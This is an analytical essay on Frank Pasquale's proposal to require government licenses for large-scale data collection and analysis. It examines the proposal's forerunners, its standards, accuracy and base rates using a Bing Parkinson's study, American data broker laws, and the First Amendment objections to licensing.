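# Frank Pasquale's proposal to license large-scale data collection and AI

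## Before 2021: privacy law by consent and by penalty

Frank Pasquale, an American law professor, has proposed requiring firms to get a government license before they collect, analyze, transfer or use personal data on a large scale. To qualify, a firm would have to show that its practices are secure, accurate, appropriate and free of discrimination, and that people can have errors about themselves corrected.

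Pasquale made the proposal in *Licensure as Data Governance*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in September 2021. At the time, he taught at Brooklyn Law School and chaired a federal advisory subcommittee on privacy in health statistics, according to the Knight Institute's profile of him. He has since moved to Cornell, where eCornell lists him as a professor at Cornell Tech and the law school.

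Privacy law in 2021 relied mainly on two tools. Under the consent model, a firm may use a person's data once that person has agreed to its terms, usually by clicking a button beneath a privacy policy. Under ex post enforcement, an authority investigates after something seems to have gone wrong, and the firm may face a fine or a lawsuit. Neither tool requires a firm to satisfy a public authority before it starts. Pasquale wanted to add that requirement for the largest firms' most troubling "data practices", his term for collecting, analysing, transferring and using data.

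A speeding fine is ex post enforcement because it applies only after a driver is caught speeding. A rule that a car must have working brakes before it goes on the road is ex ante regulation, which sets a standard that people must meet before an activity starts. Licensure goes further, making it unlawful to drive until a public authority has tested the driver and given permission. Police still give speeding tickets to licensed drivers, and Pasquale likewise wanted licenses to work alongside penalties.

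### Enforcement after the harm

Pasquale objects to ex post enforcement partly because privacy regulators have too much work and too few resources, so they bring cases late or never. For the biggest firms, the fines they do impose are "the economic equivalent of a parking ticket". American agencies can sue a firm that deceives its users, but Pasquale thinks firms often write off the penalty as a cost of doing business. European authorities have stronger legal powers under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, but he thinks they have been reluctant to use them.

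He gives no figures for any of this, and his source on Europe is a newspaper report from April 2020, when the GDPR had been in force for less than two years. The Data Ethics Commission (2019), an expert body that the German government had set up the year before, provides better support. It found that existing law already offered many instruments against abusive uses of data but that they had achieved too little, "particularly against the market giants". It called this an enforcement gap and asked for "significantly better human and material resources" for the authorities. But a government could double the budgets and raise the fines without licensing anybody, so weak enforcement alone does not justify licensing.

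More money would do less to solve what Pasquale calls the black box problem, which he considers potentially worse. Even diligent regulators and campaign groups have little idea how much data the leading firms extract or what they do with it. Trade secret law lets companies withhold valuable commercial information, nondisclosure agreements keep employees and business partners quiet, and the systems are hard to interpret even for someone with access. The Knight Institute's *Data and Democracy*, the introduction to the series in which Pasquale's essay appeared, traces part of the legal barrier to *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case in which the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property that the Constitution protects from government taking. Some lower courts and many legislatures then read the ruling broadly, and disclosure laws were struck down or weakened, even on matters as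 remote from data as cigarette ingredients. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't help either, because it does not cover private companies.

An authority that investigates on suspicion first needs some sign of wrongdoing. The best evidence for this point may be in Pasquale's earlier work on health care, though he did not write it for that purpose. *Grand Bargains for Big Data* (2013) describes how Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, polices fraud. The agency that runs Medicare requires hospitals and doctors to file standardized billing data, and its contractors search the data for outliers. A computer can reject a doctor's claims for more than twenty-four hours of work in one day, without a prosecution. The health department's inspector general put the 2008 return on fraud enforcement at seventeen dollars for every dollar spent, counting expected recoveries.

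Much of that is enforcement after the fact, and it seems to work because the enforcer can see the records. Medicare can demand them because it pays the bills. A data broker, a firm that buys and sells information about people, does not bill the government, so a regulator needs another way to get its records. A license could provide one, as could a milder rule requiring brokers to submit to audits. Pasquale does not explain why the black box calls for a license rather than audits alone.

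Other scholars think better of enforcement after the fact than Pasquale does. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog studied the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has policed American companies' privacy promises since the late 1990s. Nearly all its cases end in settlements, so the courts have produced almost no rulings. Yet companies read the settlements to learn what they may do, much as lawyers read precedents, so a handful of cases can steer thousands of firms. Solove and Hartzog conclude that no other force has shaped American privacy practice as broadly. *Informational Injury in FTC Privacy and Data Security Cases*, a submission to the agency from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, argues that rules should continue to develop case by case instead of through "onerous, top-down regulation".

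Pasquale's parking-ticket remark does not answer this, because a firm may well change its practices after reading a rival's settlement even if the fine was trivial. His other points are stronger. Firms learn from settlements to the extent that they expect to be caught, and secrecy lowers that expectation. A deception case also holds a company only to its own promises, so a company that made few has little to fear. Flexibility is a harder problem for his proposal, since a licensing authority has to write its standards before it knows what practices firms will invent.

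### What consent cannot cover

American lawyers usually call their version of the consent model "notice and choice". Rothchild set out the theory behind it in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency. In this theory, a user reads a site's privacy policy and, if she dislikes what it allows, switches to a site with better terms. If enough users do this, firms with good policies prosper.

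Pasquale argues that the theory fails in several ways. Firms collect much of their data by observation, without any contract. Google's camera cars, for example, photograph streets without asking permission from the people on them, although the company blurs their faces before it publishes the pictures. Where a contract does exist, the firm can rewrite it at will, and a user who depends on the service has to accept. Users also can't check whether firms keep their word. Thousands of companies may hold data about one person, and in the United States trade secrecy tends to block anyone who asks what they have done with it. Europeans have a legal right to ask, but no one with a job and a family has time to send thousands of requests and study the replies.

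His last objection is to the model's underlying comparison with property. A homeowner can change the locks after a burglary, but someone who overlooked one clause or trusted one careless company cannot withdraw data that others have since copied into many databases.

Consent is weaker still when people need what they get in return for it. Pasquale notes that lenders offer credit to people with a "thin credit file", meaning too little repayment history for an ordinary loan, in return for access to their social media. He imagines a borrower who agrees, in a sense, to let the lender download everything on her phone and resell it in exchange for a cheaper car loan. Requiring consent can also prevent good uses of data, because people who fear misuse withhold theirs from medical researchers.

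*Notice and Choice Must Go* refers to more than twenty years of such criticism and asks why lawmakers still chose notice and choice for the GDPR and California's privacy statute. That description fits Europe less well than America, because the GDPR also requires firms to collect data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", a rule Pasquale cites in a note.

A case from July 2021 illustrates several of these objections. The Pillar, a Catholic news publication, reported that a high-ranking American cleric used the gay dating app Grindr. Pasquale takes the background from the journalist Molly Olmsted, who asked a privacy engineer how the data had probably traveled. In the engineer's account, Grindr let an advertising network see its users' information, the network sold a data set to a broker, and the broker sold it to The Pillar or to whoever supplied The Pillar. The cleric had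 probably agreed only to the app's terms, and each sale took the information further from that agreement. A later fine could not have undone the exposure. The engineer's reconstruction may be wrong in its details, but Grindr was already known to share sensitive data. It came out in 2018 that the app had shared users' locations and HIV status with outside analytics firms. A license for large-scale data practices would cover the network and the broker, but probably not a small publication that buys from them.

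Few defenders of notice claim that privacy policies work. Ryan Calo (2012), in *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)*, concedes that they neither help consumers protect themselves nor discipline the market. He suspects that regulators picked the wrong kind of notice. People might learn more from what he calls "visceral" notice, a warning built into the experience of using a product, such as a phone camera's audible click. He wants more study of it before anyone gives up on notice. *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* argues that users need more information as systems grow more complex. Because Congress looks unlikely to pass the substantive rules that critics want, the paper says it would be imprudent "to sacrifice what tools we have for better tools we may never get".

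Calo's suggestion might address the problem of unread privacy policies, but it cannot help with the broker in the Grindr case, whom the user never meets and who has no screen on which to display a warning. Pasquale can fairly reply that a license need not abolish notice. He has no answer, however, to the political argument that Congress might never enact a licensing requirement.

Pasquale also gives an older example from the 2000s, when companies assured American patients that large databases of their prescriptions would help them in an emergency. If a patient fell ill far from home, a doctor could see which drugs they took and avoid a dangerous combination. That use did not turn a quick profit and never became widespread. Private insurers instead searched the databases for signs of "preexisting conditions" and denied people coverage on that basis.

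Pasquale presents this as a failure of late and partial regulation, which is only partly right. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required insurers to accept applicants and banned limits on preexisting conditions. Pasquale concedes in a note that the act made the insurers' practice "much less menacing to most consumers", though he adds that Congress could repeal it or the Supreme Court strike it down. Patients had lacked a rule against the harmful use, and the act supplied one through an ordinary prohibition, without licensing. The case is stronger evidence against relying on consent, because patients who welcomed the databases for emergencies had no say in what insurers did with them.

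### Forerunners

Proposals to require permission in advance came to data from other fields. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, Saule Omarova argued in *License to Deal* (2012) that financial institutions should need government approval before they market complex products such as derivatives. A bank would have to prove that the product served an economic purpose and would not endanger the financial system, and that the bank could manage the product's risks. Omarova put the burden of proof on the bank because it has the best access to the relevant information and the strongest motive to withhold it, a reason that bears directly on the black box problem.

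Pasquale started with health care. In the "grand bargain" of his 2013 article, government would subsidize secure data systems and regulators would get full access to key data from them. This access was a condition of public funding, and nobody needed a license. In *Redescribing Health Privacy* (2014), he wrote about "runaway data" and an "unmonitorable diversity of data sources", early forms of the argument that no one can audit every firm. By his own account, he had moved toward licensure by the time of *The Black Box Society* (2015), his book on secret algorithms in finance and internet search.

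Andrew Tutt, a government lawyer who thanked Pasquale for his help, applied the idea to software in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He modeled his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before anyone may sell it. Developers would have to show that certain complex and dangerous algorithms were safe and effective for their intended use. Tutt expected lawsuits and criminal law to work poorly for machine learning, because even the engineers often cannot predict or explain its failures.

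In October 2019 the German Data Ethics Commission gave the idea official backing. It sorted algorithmic systems into five levels by their potential for harm and recommended licensing or preliminary checks at the third and fourth levels and a full or partial ban at the fifth. For example, a system that shows customers different prices according to their profiles might need a license, according to Fortune (2019). The commission proposed these checks "as a supplement to the existing regulations", and Pasquale would later describe his proposal the same way.

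Pasquale's last proposal before the essay was more cautious. On July 30, 2021, he and the law professor Gianclaudio Malgieri published *If You Don't Trust A.I. Yet, You're Not Wrong* in the New York Times, urging the United States to follow the EU's proposed AI Act. They asked for bans on some uses of AI and for documentation and oversight of high-risk ones, but did not mention a license. Two months later, Pasquale called for requiring firms to get a license before they gather data. This was an earlier stage than Omarova or Tutt had proposed, and there may be no product yet to approve at that point.

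## The 2021 essay: a license before large-scale data use

Policymakers tend to presume that a firm's data practices are legal, and Pasquale wants to reverse that presumption for large data collectors, brokers and analysts. His proposed license would cover analysis as well as collection, so a firm that held its data lawfully would still need permission to derive new kinds of facts or predictions about people from it.

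### What an applicant would have to show

Pasquale lists his five standards (security, nondiscrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability) in one sentence without defining them, so readers have to infer what they mean from examples elsewhere in the essay.

Pasquale gives the most detail on nondiscrimination. Credit law already forbids lenders from counting certain traits against a borrower, and he would extend such rules to other fields. A firm would demonstrate to an authorized testing and certification body that its system does not process data on forbidden grounds, and the authority would license only the systems that pass. As he describes it, the test covers a system's inputs. A system that is not given a person's race can still use a home address that largely reveals it, so a certifier would have to examine the results too.

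Appropriateness concerns the purpose. Pasquale thinks a state may reasonably keep a database of terrorists' faces, but that using such powerful technology to ticket speeders is "like using a sledgehammer to kill a fly". An authority could allow the same tool to be used to spot disease outbreaks but not to catch benefit cheats.

Pasquale says least about correctability. Since January 2023, Californians have had the right to make businesses correct false information about them, according to the California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*. California created this right without a licensing system, but it helps only people who know which business holds the false information.

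### Who applies first

Pasquale would start with the largest firms' most troubling practices and reach smaller firms "only gradually (if at all)". He asks whether it would be troubling to make firms that hold sensitive data on more than 1 million people demonstrate basic security before they collect more. Under that rule, a start-up could gather data on 900,000 people without passing this check. This is milder than a ban on all unlicensed collection, and it lets the authority inspect a firm's record of handling data, which a firm with no data would not have.

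He also allows that older practices might be "grandfathered", meaning the law would treat them as already licensed. That would make the change easier for firms to accept, but it would exempt the databases that worry him most. It would also favor incumbents, because only newcomers would have to apply for a license. The million-person example avoids much of this problem, because an old database would need a license before its owner could enlarge it.

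Pasquale cites several existing or proposed laws to show that lawmakers can write rules that apply only above a certain size. Two were EU proposals that have since become law. The Digital Services Act still puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission applied this threshold to ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox on August 31, 2026, bringing the total to 28 services, as the law firm Slaughter and May reported in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The Digital Markets Act, a competition law, still uses 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year, alongside financial tests that Pasquale does not mention. The Commission kept the criteria unchanged in its first review of that law, *DMA Review*.

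Pasquale gives California's threshold for covering a company as 50,000 residents, but the statute he cites also counted households and devices. Since 2023 the threshold has been 100,000 residents or households. The law also covers companies with high revenue, regardless of how many people they hold data on.

A company that crosses one of these thresholds takes on new duties but keeps operating while it adapts. ChatGPT, for example, has until January 2027 to comply. The laws therefore support Pasquale's proposal by showing that thresholds can be drafted, but they offer little evidence of how a regulator would cope with deciding whether each company may proceed. The European thresholds, which count users, would also work badly for data brokers. A broker may have files on every adult in a country and no users, so a licensing law would have to count the people in the data, as California does.

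### Permissible purposes in Brown's draft

Pasquale turned to the draft Data Accountability and Transparency Act, which contains no license, for the question of which uses to allow. Sherrod Brown, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, released the draft on June 18, 2020. The announcement from the Senate Banking Committee (2020) called the consent model "ineffective" and said the bill would replace it with strict limits on collecting, using and sharing data.

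Section 101 of the draft bars a "data aggregator" from collecting, using or sharing personal data unless it can demonstrate that the data is "strictly necessary to carry out a permissible purpose". According to the law firm Hunton in *Senator Brown Unveils Discussion Draft of Comprehensive Privacy Bill*, Section 102 lists twelve permissible purposes, and the draft bans targeted advertising outright, along with mixing personal data from several apps or services. One purpose is scientific, historical or statistical research in the public interest, but only where anonymized data would not be enough. Another section forbids using personal data to discriminate in housing, employment, credit or insurance. The draft would also have created a federal agency to enforce these rules.

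Brown's definition of an aggregator covers anyone who handles more than a trivial amount of personal data, except individuals doing so for personal reasons. Brown went much further here than Pasquale, who wanted to spare small firms.

Brown's draft was more lenient on timing. A company would decide for itself that its purpose was on the list and begin, and it would have to prove its case only if the new agency challenged it. Pasquale acknowledges that Brown was "not embracing licensure" and suggests that a stricter version might eventually require data brokers to get a license, which would mean producing the same proof before they started.

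Critics already thought the draft, which Congress never enacted, gave the government too much power. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021), a free-market legal group, objected to an agency that could "regulate the permissible use of all data". A size threshold would address part of this complaint, but letting the agency refuse permission would give it more power over every firm it covered.

### One tremor, three applicants

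Pasquale illustrates the difference that purpose makes with a study of users of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In *Detecting neurodegenerative disorders from web search signals*, White, Doraiswamy and Horvitz (2018) examined 18 months of American search logs from which Microsoft had removed identifying details. They selected about 31.3 million people who had searched for symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Of these, 703 had also typed a statement about themselves, such as "just diagnosed with parkinsons". The researchers treated the 703 as patients and trained a program to tell them apart from everyone else.

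The program used the words people searched for, how often they repeated a search, their likely age and sex, and how they moved the mouse. It counted a tremor when the cursor wobbled by up to 20 pixels. It found 83.1 percent of the 703 when set to a level that wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others, and 34.6 percent at a level that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent.

Pasquale worries about technology that marks someone as likely to develop a grave illness. The study supports a narrower claim, because White and colleagues say their program probably detects disease that people already have. The program gave more weight to repeated searches than to tremors. Detecting existing disease would be just as intrusive, since a person who has told nobody about a diagnosis has as much reason to object as a person who doesn't know of one.

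Suppose that three organizations now apply for a license to use the program.

A later paper, *Population-scale hand tremor analysis via anonymized mouse cursor signals*, proposes opt-in screening, and Pasquale says in a note that we may want our doctors to have such information. A hospital that wanted to screen consenting patients would have a good case on appropriateness but a weak one on accuracy, because White and colleagues had no medical records to confirm who was ill. The hospital would first need a trial with diagnosed patients. The program also uses age and sex, which are ordinary facts in medicine, so a nondiscrimination rule that banned those inputs outright would exclude the hospital. Brown's draft avoids this problem by tying its discrimination rule to housing, jobs, credit and insurance.

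Under Brown's research purpose, a research team studying how tremors change over time would have to use anonymized data if that were enough, and the Bing study suggests it often would be. The team could publish its general findings about tremors, but nobody could use them against a particular person.

The team's data, however, would come from a company such as Microsoft, which collects these logs to improve its search results. An authority reviewing the recording of mouse movements in 2015 might well have seen nothing wrong with it. The health risk became visible only when somebody analyzed the data. Pasquale's proposal deals with this problem by licensing analysis separately, though this would require a second application.

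An insurer might want to predict which customers may soon need long-term care, with no plan to improve anyone's health. Pasquale would bar it from making that inference at all. Brown's draft would also forbid the use, since it protects people from discrimination based on disability or "biometric information", which Pasquale reads as including hand movements. An ordinary ban could therefore stop the insurer, just as the Affordable Care Act dealt with preexisting conditions. But someone has to discover a breach of a ban, whereas a license would require the insurer, or a broker that sold it the scores, to describe the plan to an official before starting. This earlier disclosure helps only with firms that apply honestly.

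### How accurate is accurate enough?

The accuracy standard is harder for an authority to apply than it looks. Pasquale mentions an AI program that read writing samples and "predicted, with 75 percent accuracy," who would get Alzheimer's disease. He took the figure from a newspaper. Scientific American's *AI Assesses Alzheimer's Risk by Analyzing Word Usage* gives it as 70 percent and describes the study behind it. Volunteers in a long-running heart study had written descriptions of a picture of a kitchen while they were healthy, and IBM researchers later used those descriptions. The data set had 40 people who later developed dementia and 40 who did not, so random guessing would have been right about half the time.

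Far fewer than half of the general population will fall ill, which changes how likely a flagged person is to do so. In an invented example, a firm screens 1 million people, 1 percent of whom will get the disease. Its program correctly flags 75 percent of those who will fall ill (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 75 percent of those who won't (its specificity).

- Of the 10,000 people who will fall ill, the program flags 7,500.
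- Of the 990,000 who will stay healthy, it wrongly flags 247,500.
- Of the 255,000 flags in total, about 3 percent are right.

A program that flagged nobody would be useless, but it would still be 99 percent accurate on the same million people. The public would therefore learn very little from a license whose only requirement was "75 percent accuracy".

The Bing results show the same effect with real numbers. The right-hand columns below apply the published error rates to the 703 people who reported a diagnosis and the 31,321,070 who did not.

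| Others wrongly flagged | Reported patients found | Right flags | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.2% | 662 | 6,264,214 |
| 10% | 83.1% | 584 | 3,132,107 |
| 1% | 42.0% | 295 | 313,211 |
| 0.1% | 34.6% | 243 | 31,321 |

Even in the last row, fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. The true share must be somewhat higher, though nobody knows by how much, because some people with Parkinson's will have searched for their symptoms without mentioning a diagnosis in their Bing searches.

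Whether such error rates are tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. In the invented case, a hospital that offered each flagged person a cheap and harmless follow-up test might do some good. An insurer that turned them all away would be wrong about 97 people in every 100. It might still make money, since the people it refused would be three times as likely to fall ill as the average customer. A program can therefore be profitable even when it is far too inaccurate to be fair. An authority would have to set a separate accuracy standard for each use and say whether it cared more about missed cases or false alarms. Pasquale does not discuss any of this.

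### Who would judge the applications

Pasquale starts from the premise that privacy regulators have too few staff, yet his proposal would give them more work. Regulators can currently choose which cases to pursue, but a licensing authority would have to judge every application it received. The two examples above suggest that reviewing a single application could require statisticians, doctors and lawyers.

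Pasquale's main reply is that the burden of proof would fall on the firm. Today a regulator has to find out what a company does and then show that it broke the law. Under a license, the company would have to assemble the evidence before it could start. Delay would hurt the applicant, which gives it a reason to be forthcoming. This is a real advantage, and Omarova had relied on it for banks, but officials would still have to check evidence that the applicant selected. Certification bodies could do some of the checking, though they would need supervision if the firms they tested also paid them.

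As a funding model, Pasquale points in a note to agencies that fund themselves. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, for example, drug companies pay fees that help support the Food and Drug Administration. Firms that hold data on millions of people could presumably afford similar fees. But a data firm may change its software every week, whereas a drug stays the same after approval, so the authority would need a rule on which changes require a new application. Including minor changes would overwhelm it with paperwork, while exempting too many would mean that a firm's practices could eventually differ greatly from what it had described.

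Phasing in the licenses is his most practical reply. How well it works depends on whether the threshold for needing a license counts a service's users or the people in a firm's data. At the EU's threshold of 45 million users, an authority would deal with a few dozen services. Counting people in the data would bring in many more firms. *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?*, a report by the advocacy group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, lists more than 750 data brokers across five state registries. Nobody has shown how many of them hold sensitive data on a million people, but an authority could start with the biggest brokers and learn from a manageable number before going further.

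Pasquale admits that he has sketched only "the first steps". He leaves for later work the grounds on which an authority could refuse a license and the resources it would need to begin. Without clear grounds for refusal, a firm cannot know what to build, and a court cannot easily tell a fair decision from an arbitrary one. Nobody can say whether licensing would relieve the shortage of staff or make it worse until someone estimates the resources required.

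### What American law now asks of data brokers

Since 2021 American lawmakers have put new duties on data brokers, mostly through registration. California has gone furthest. Under its Delete Act, any business that worked as a data broker in the previous year must register by January 31, pay a fee and disclose what kinds of sensitive data it collected. It must also say whether it shared data with certain buyers, including foreign adversaries and developers of generative AI. *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), a notice from the state privacy agency, CalPrivacy, sets the fine at $200 for each day that a broker fails to register properly.

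Unlike a license, registration comes after a broker has traded for a year, and the agency does not first decide whether the broker's practices are secure, accurate or fair. Registration gives the state some information about an opaque industry, but this depends on brokers telling the truth, and CalPrivacy says it has caught some filing incorrect information. The penalties are modest. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports a fine of $36,400 for a Virginia broker that registered late, which equals 182 days at the standard daily rate.

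The Delete Act also lets Californians send one deletion request to all registered brokers through a state website. Brokers had to begin processing these requests on August 1, 2026. This partly answers Pasquale's complaint that nobody has time to write to thousands of companies. But each person still has to make a request, and brokers delete the data only after they have obtained it. Just over 300,000 people were due to have data deleted when the duty began, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California's Delete Act forces brokers to erase personal data starting Aug. 1* (2026). California has about 39 million people.

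A New Jersey law in effect since June 2026 bans sales of sensitive data and requires data brokers to register and pay a potentially large fee. The state soon postponed registration and the fee until spring, as Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law* reports, and agreed to consider complaints that the ban was unclear. Companies that sell data to political campaigns were also pressing for changes, and the headline of Greenwood (2026), *'It Would Cost Us Millions'*, comes from one complaint about the cost. A licensing authority funded by fees could face the same resistance.

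National security law comes closest to requiring permission in advance. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 forbids American firms to sell large sets of sensitive personal data to buyers linked to six "countries of concern", including China and Russia. Its size thresholds vary with the type of data, from 100 people for human genomes to 10,000 for health or financial records, and so are finer than a single threshold of 1 million. Firms can ask the department for a license to make a forbidden sale, so the rule starts from a prohibition and lets the government grant exceptions, as Pasquale proposed. However, it applies only to foreign access, and a broker needs no license under the rule to collect the same records or sell them to an insurer in Ohio.

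## The free speech objection, 2011 to 2026

An American company that had to apply for one of Pasquale's licenses would probably sue. The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge "the freedom of speech", and the company would argue that gathering facts about people, analyzing them and selling the results is speech. Pasquale expected this challenge and devoted a part of his essay to it.

### Why data might count as speech

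The objection's main precedent is *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), a case about drug marketing. Pharmacies keep records of which doctors prescribe which drugs, and many sold these records to data firms, whose reports helped drug sales representatives tailor their pitches to each doctor. In 2007 Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug companies from using them that way, unless the doctor agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three.

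Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". A data broker creates information when it compiles a file on someone and disseminates it when it sells the file. Kennedy saw "a strong argument" that the pharmacy records were speech, but he instead decided the case on the ground that Vermont's law burdened particular speakers because of what they had to say. The law let researchers, insurers and journalists use the records but shut out drug marketers.

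Jane Bambauer, a law professor, goes further in *Is Data Speech?* (2014). She argues that the First Amendment protects a right to create knowledge, and that data troubles lawmakers only because people can learn from it. Privacy laws, she writes, "regulate minds, not technology". Tushnet's *Santa Clara Internet Law WIP part 4* (2013) records her telling a conference that the amendment comes into play whenever the government deliberately keeps people from knowing something. Pasquale's plan to stop an insurer from inferring Parkinson's disease from mouse movements comes close to that.

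Pasquale's proposal raises a further problem because a license requires permission in advance. American courts presume that a prior restraint, a government bar on speech before it happens, is unconstitutional. Suspicion of licensing goes back to England's Printing Act of 1662, which punished anyone who published a book without a license and let an official suppress whatever he found heretical or seditious. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court called such licensing the "core abuse" at which the First Amendment was aimed.

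Judges apply one of two tests to other laws that burden speech. Strict scrutiny applies to content-based laws, which single out topics or messages. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually fails. Intermediate scrutiny applies to content-neutral laws, which must be substantially related to an important interest. Even then, the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural", a Supreme Court phrase that Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) quote in *Intentionally Unintentional*. Some of Pasquale's examples would be weak evidence of this. He says that firms could use writing samples to predict Alzheimer's disease, but he names no firm that has refused anyone on that basis. The insurers that searched prescription databases are better evidence.

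### How far *Sorrell* reaches

Neil Richards, a scholar of privacy law, has long argued that most data privacy law is constitutional. He points out in *Reconciling Data Privacy and the First Amendment*, written before *Sorrell*, that many commercial rules that restrict what people may say have never triggered heightened scrutiny. Securities law, for example, limits what a company may tell investors. Almost every business now relies on data, so if all data were speech, much ordinary economic regulation would be in constitutional doubt.

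*Sorrell* is compatible with this view. Kennedy wrote that Vermont might have allowed disclosure "in only a few narrow and well-justified circumstances", as the federal health privacy law HIPAA does, and that such a statute would present "quite a different case". Vermont lost partly because its law restricted too little. A law that barred large-scale data use in general and then licensed a short list of purposes would be closer to HIPAA than to Vermont's law.

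The list of permissible purposes could still raise a free speech problem. Senator Brown's draft, Pasquale's model for the list, allows research and bans targeted advertising, which is much the same choice that Vermont made. The insurer is an easier case for the government because refusing a customer is a decision, whereas Vermont's drug companies wanted the data to persuade doctors. A legislature could therefore reduce the risk by applying the license to decisions about insurance, jobs and credit, and dealing with advertising in a separate law.

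Kennedy also accepted that "private decisionmaking can avoid governmental partiality", so a privacy law that leaves a real choice to each individual has a better chance in court. The consent model, which Pasquale considers a failure, may therefore be safer constitutionally than licensing. Vermont's consent clause did not save its law, because the choice it gave doctors was "contrived". Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent would have helped Pasquale more, since Breyer saw the law as ordinary regulation of a commercial enterprise and would not have applied heightened scrutiny.

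Pasquale mentions neither *Sorrell* nor prior restraint in his essay, and he cites Bambauer only in a note. That is a serious gap in an essay published ten years after the *Sorrell* ruling, and readers must test his answers against cases he did not discuss.

### The parade permit

Pasquale compares a data license to a parade permit. A city may make marchers apply for one because the public needs safe and orderly streets, and courts accept such limits on the "time, place, and manner" of speech. He concludes that a data license may face only intermediate scrutiny.

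*Thomas* is a good test of the comparison. Chicago required a permit for any event of more than fifty people in a public park. Organizers of rallies for legal marijuana sued after receiving some permits and being denied others. The Court ruled unanimously for the city. Justice Antonin Scalia stressed that picnickers and soccer players had to apply too, and that none of the thirteen grounds for refusal concerned what a speaker might say. The park authority had to decide within 28 days and explain any refusal. Applicants could appeal to its superintendent and then to a court.

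The fifty-person limit is a size trigger, and the Court accepted it, which helps Pasquale. But a park permit is easier to justify because a park is public property and someone has to coordinate rallies that can't use the same lawn at once. Data brokers can hold the same data on their own computers without interfering with each other, so the government would need to defend a data license on some other ground, such as privacy or security.

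Pasquale's appropriateness standard is the biggest obstacle. The Court upheld Chicago's grounds for refusal because they were "reasonably specific and objective". Whether a use of data is appropriate is a matter of opinion, and Pasquale leaves it to later work to define the grounds for denying a license. An official with that much discretion could approve a broker that sells voter profiles to one party and refuse one that sells them to the other.

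A legislature could replace the standard with a closed list of forbidden uses, such as predicting illness in order to refuse insurance, and could copy Chicago's deadlines, written reasons and appeals. The 28-day deadline would be harder to copy, because it leaves little time to check the error rates of a program like the one that searched Bing logs for signs of Parkinson's disease. The security requirements need less revision, since a rule about encryption applies whatever the data is about.

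### Who has to prove what

In *Governing AI R&D*, Alex Mark and Aaron Scher (2025) study how American courts might treat licenses for AI models, and much of their analysis also applies to licenses for data collection. They say that if a license covers protected speech, the law must set clear standards, require prompt decisions and allow court review, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a denial. Pasquale instead puts the burden on the applicant, which was his main answer to the worry that regulators have too few staff.

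Mark and Scher say that content-neutral schemes regulating only the time, place and manner of speech need none of these safeguards. That goes slightly too far, because *Thomas* still requires adequate standards and effective court review. *Thomas* also concerned a public forum, and a court might not extend it to privately owned databases.

Splitting the burden of proof would meet most of this objection. The firm would have to hand over the evidence, and the authority would have to prove a ground for refusal. Chicago could turn down an application that was incomplete or contained a material falsehood, and a data authority could presumably do the same. The firm would still have to disclose how its program works, which is much of what Pasquale wanted. But the authority would have to grant the license if nobody could tell whether the program was accurate enough.

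### Data that acts

Pasquale's most ambitious answer is that computer data falls outside the kind of language that free speech law protects. Drawing on *Automated Media*, a 2020 book by Mark Andrejevic, he argues that a person has to interpret a sentence, but a computer does not interpret data. In what Pasquale calls "operational language", data has immediate effects once it enters the system. If a lender's program rejects every applicant with a score below 600, a score of 580 produces a refusal without anyone needing to read it or be persuaded by it.

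This describes automated decisions well, but not a broker's file that a human buyer reads, or the Grindr data that The Pillar turned into a news story. The reports in *Sorrell* also went to people, who used them to plan conversations.

Courts have considered a similar argument about software. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption programs, and two researchers challenged the rules in cases that Atkinson and colleagues describe. In *Bernstein*, a federal appeals court held that the researcher's source code was expression and that the licensing rule was a prior restraint, though the court later withdrew the opinion. In *Junger*, another appeals court agreed that source code is speech but applied only intermediate scrutiny, because the rules were aimed at what the code did. If courts treated data the way *Junger* treated code, Pasquale would get about half of what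 he wants, because data that performs a function would still have some protection, though less than other speech.

Credit law gives him firmer support. The Fair Credit Reporting Act keeps some information out of credit reports, such as arrests more than seven years old, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders' scoring systems from using race, religion or marital status. These laws limit which facts may go into a prediction about a person, as Pasquale's license would. He says in a note that nobody has successfully challenged the limits on credit reports as content-based restrictions. In notes on a later discussion of Bambauer's paper, Tushnet (2013) lists *Trans Union v. FTC* as a case that allowed restrictions on credit report data.

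The limits have survived even though a 1985 Supreme Court opinion, which Kennedy cited in *Sorrell*, treated credit reports as speech. That undercuts the claim about operational language, but it helps Pasquale's larger case because a law can restrict data about people even if that data is speech. However, neither credit act requires a lender to get its scoring formula approved before using it, so the acts are precedents for Pasquale's standards but not for a license.

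### Clearview and the speech that databases chill

Pasquale also argues that size triggers would "blunt the impact" of licensing on expression, since small speakers would never have to apply. Fewer speakers would then have a complaint, but the large firms still covered have free speech rights too. In a 1983 case that *Sorrell* cites, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper that fell mainly on a few big newspapers. A threshold is easier to defend when the danger grows with size, as it does with security, because a leak from a firm with a million files harms more people than a leak from a firm with a hundred.

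Pasquale's last answer is that large databases themselves discourage speech. People may hesitate to join a protest if the police can scan a face in the crowd and get a name, address and job from a private company.

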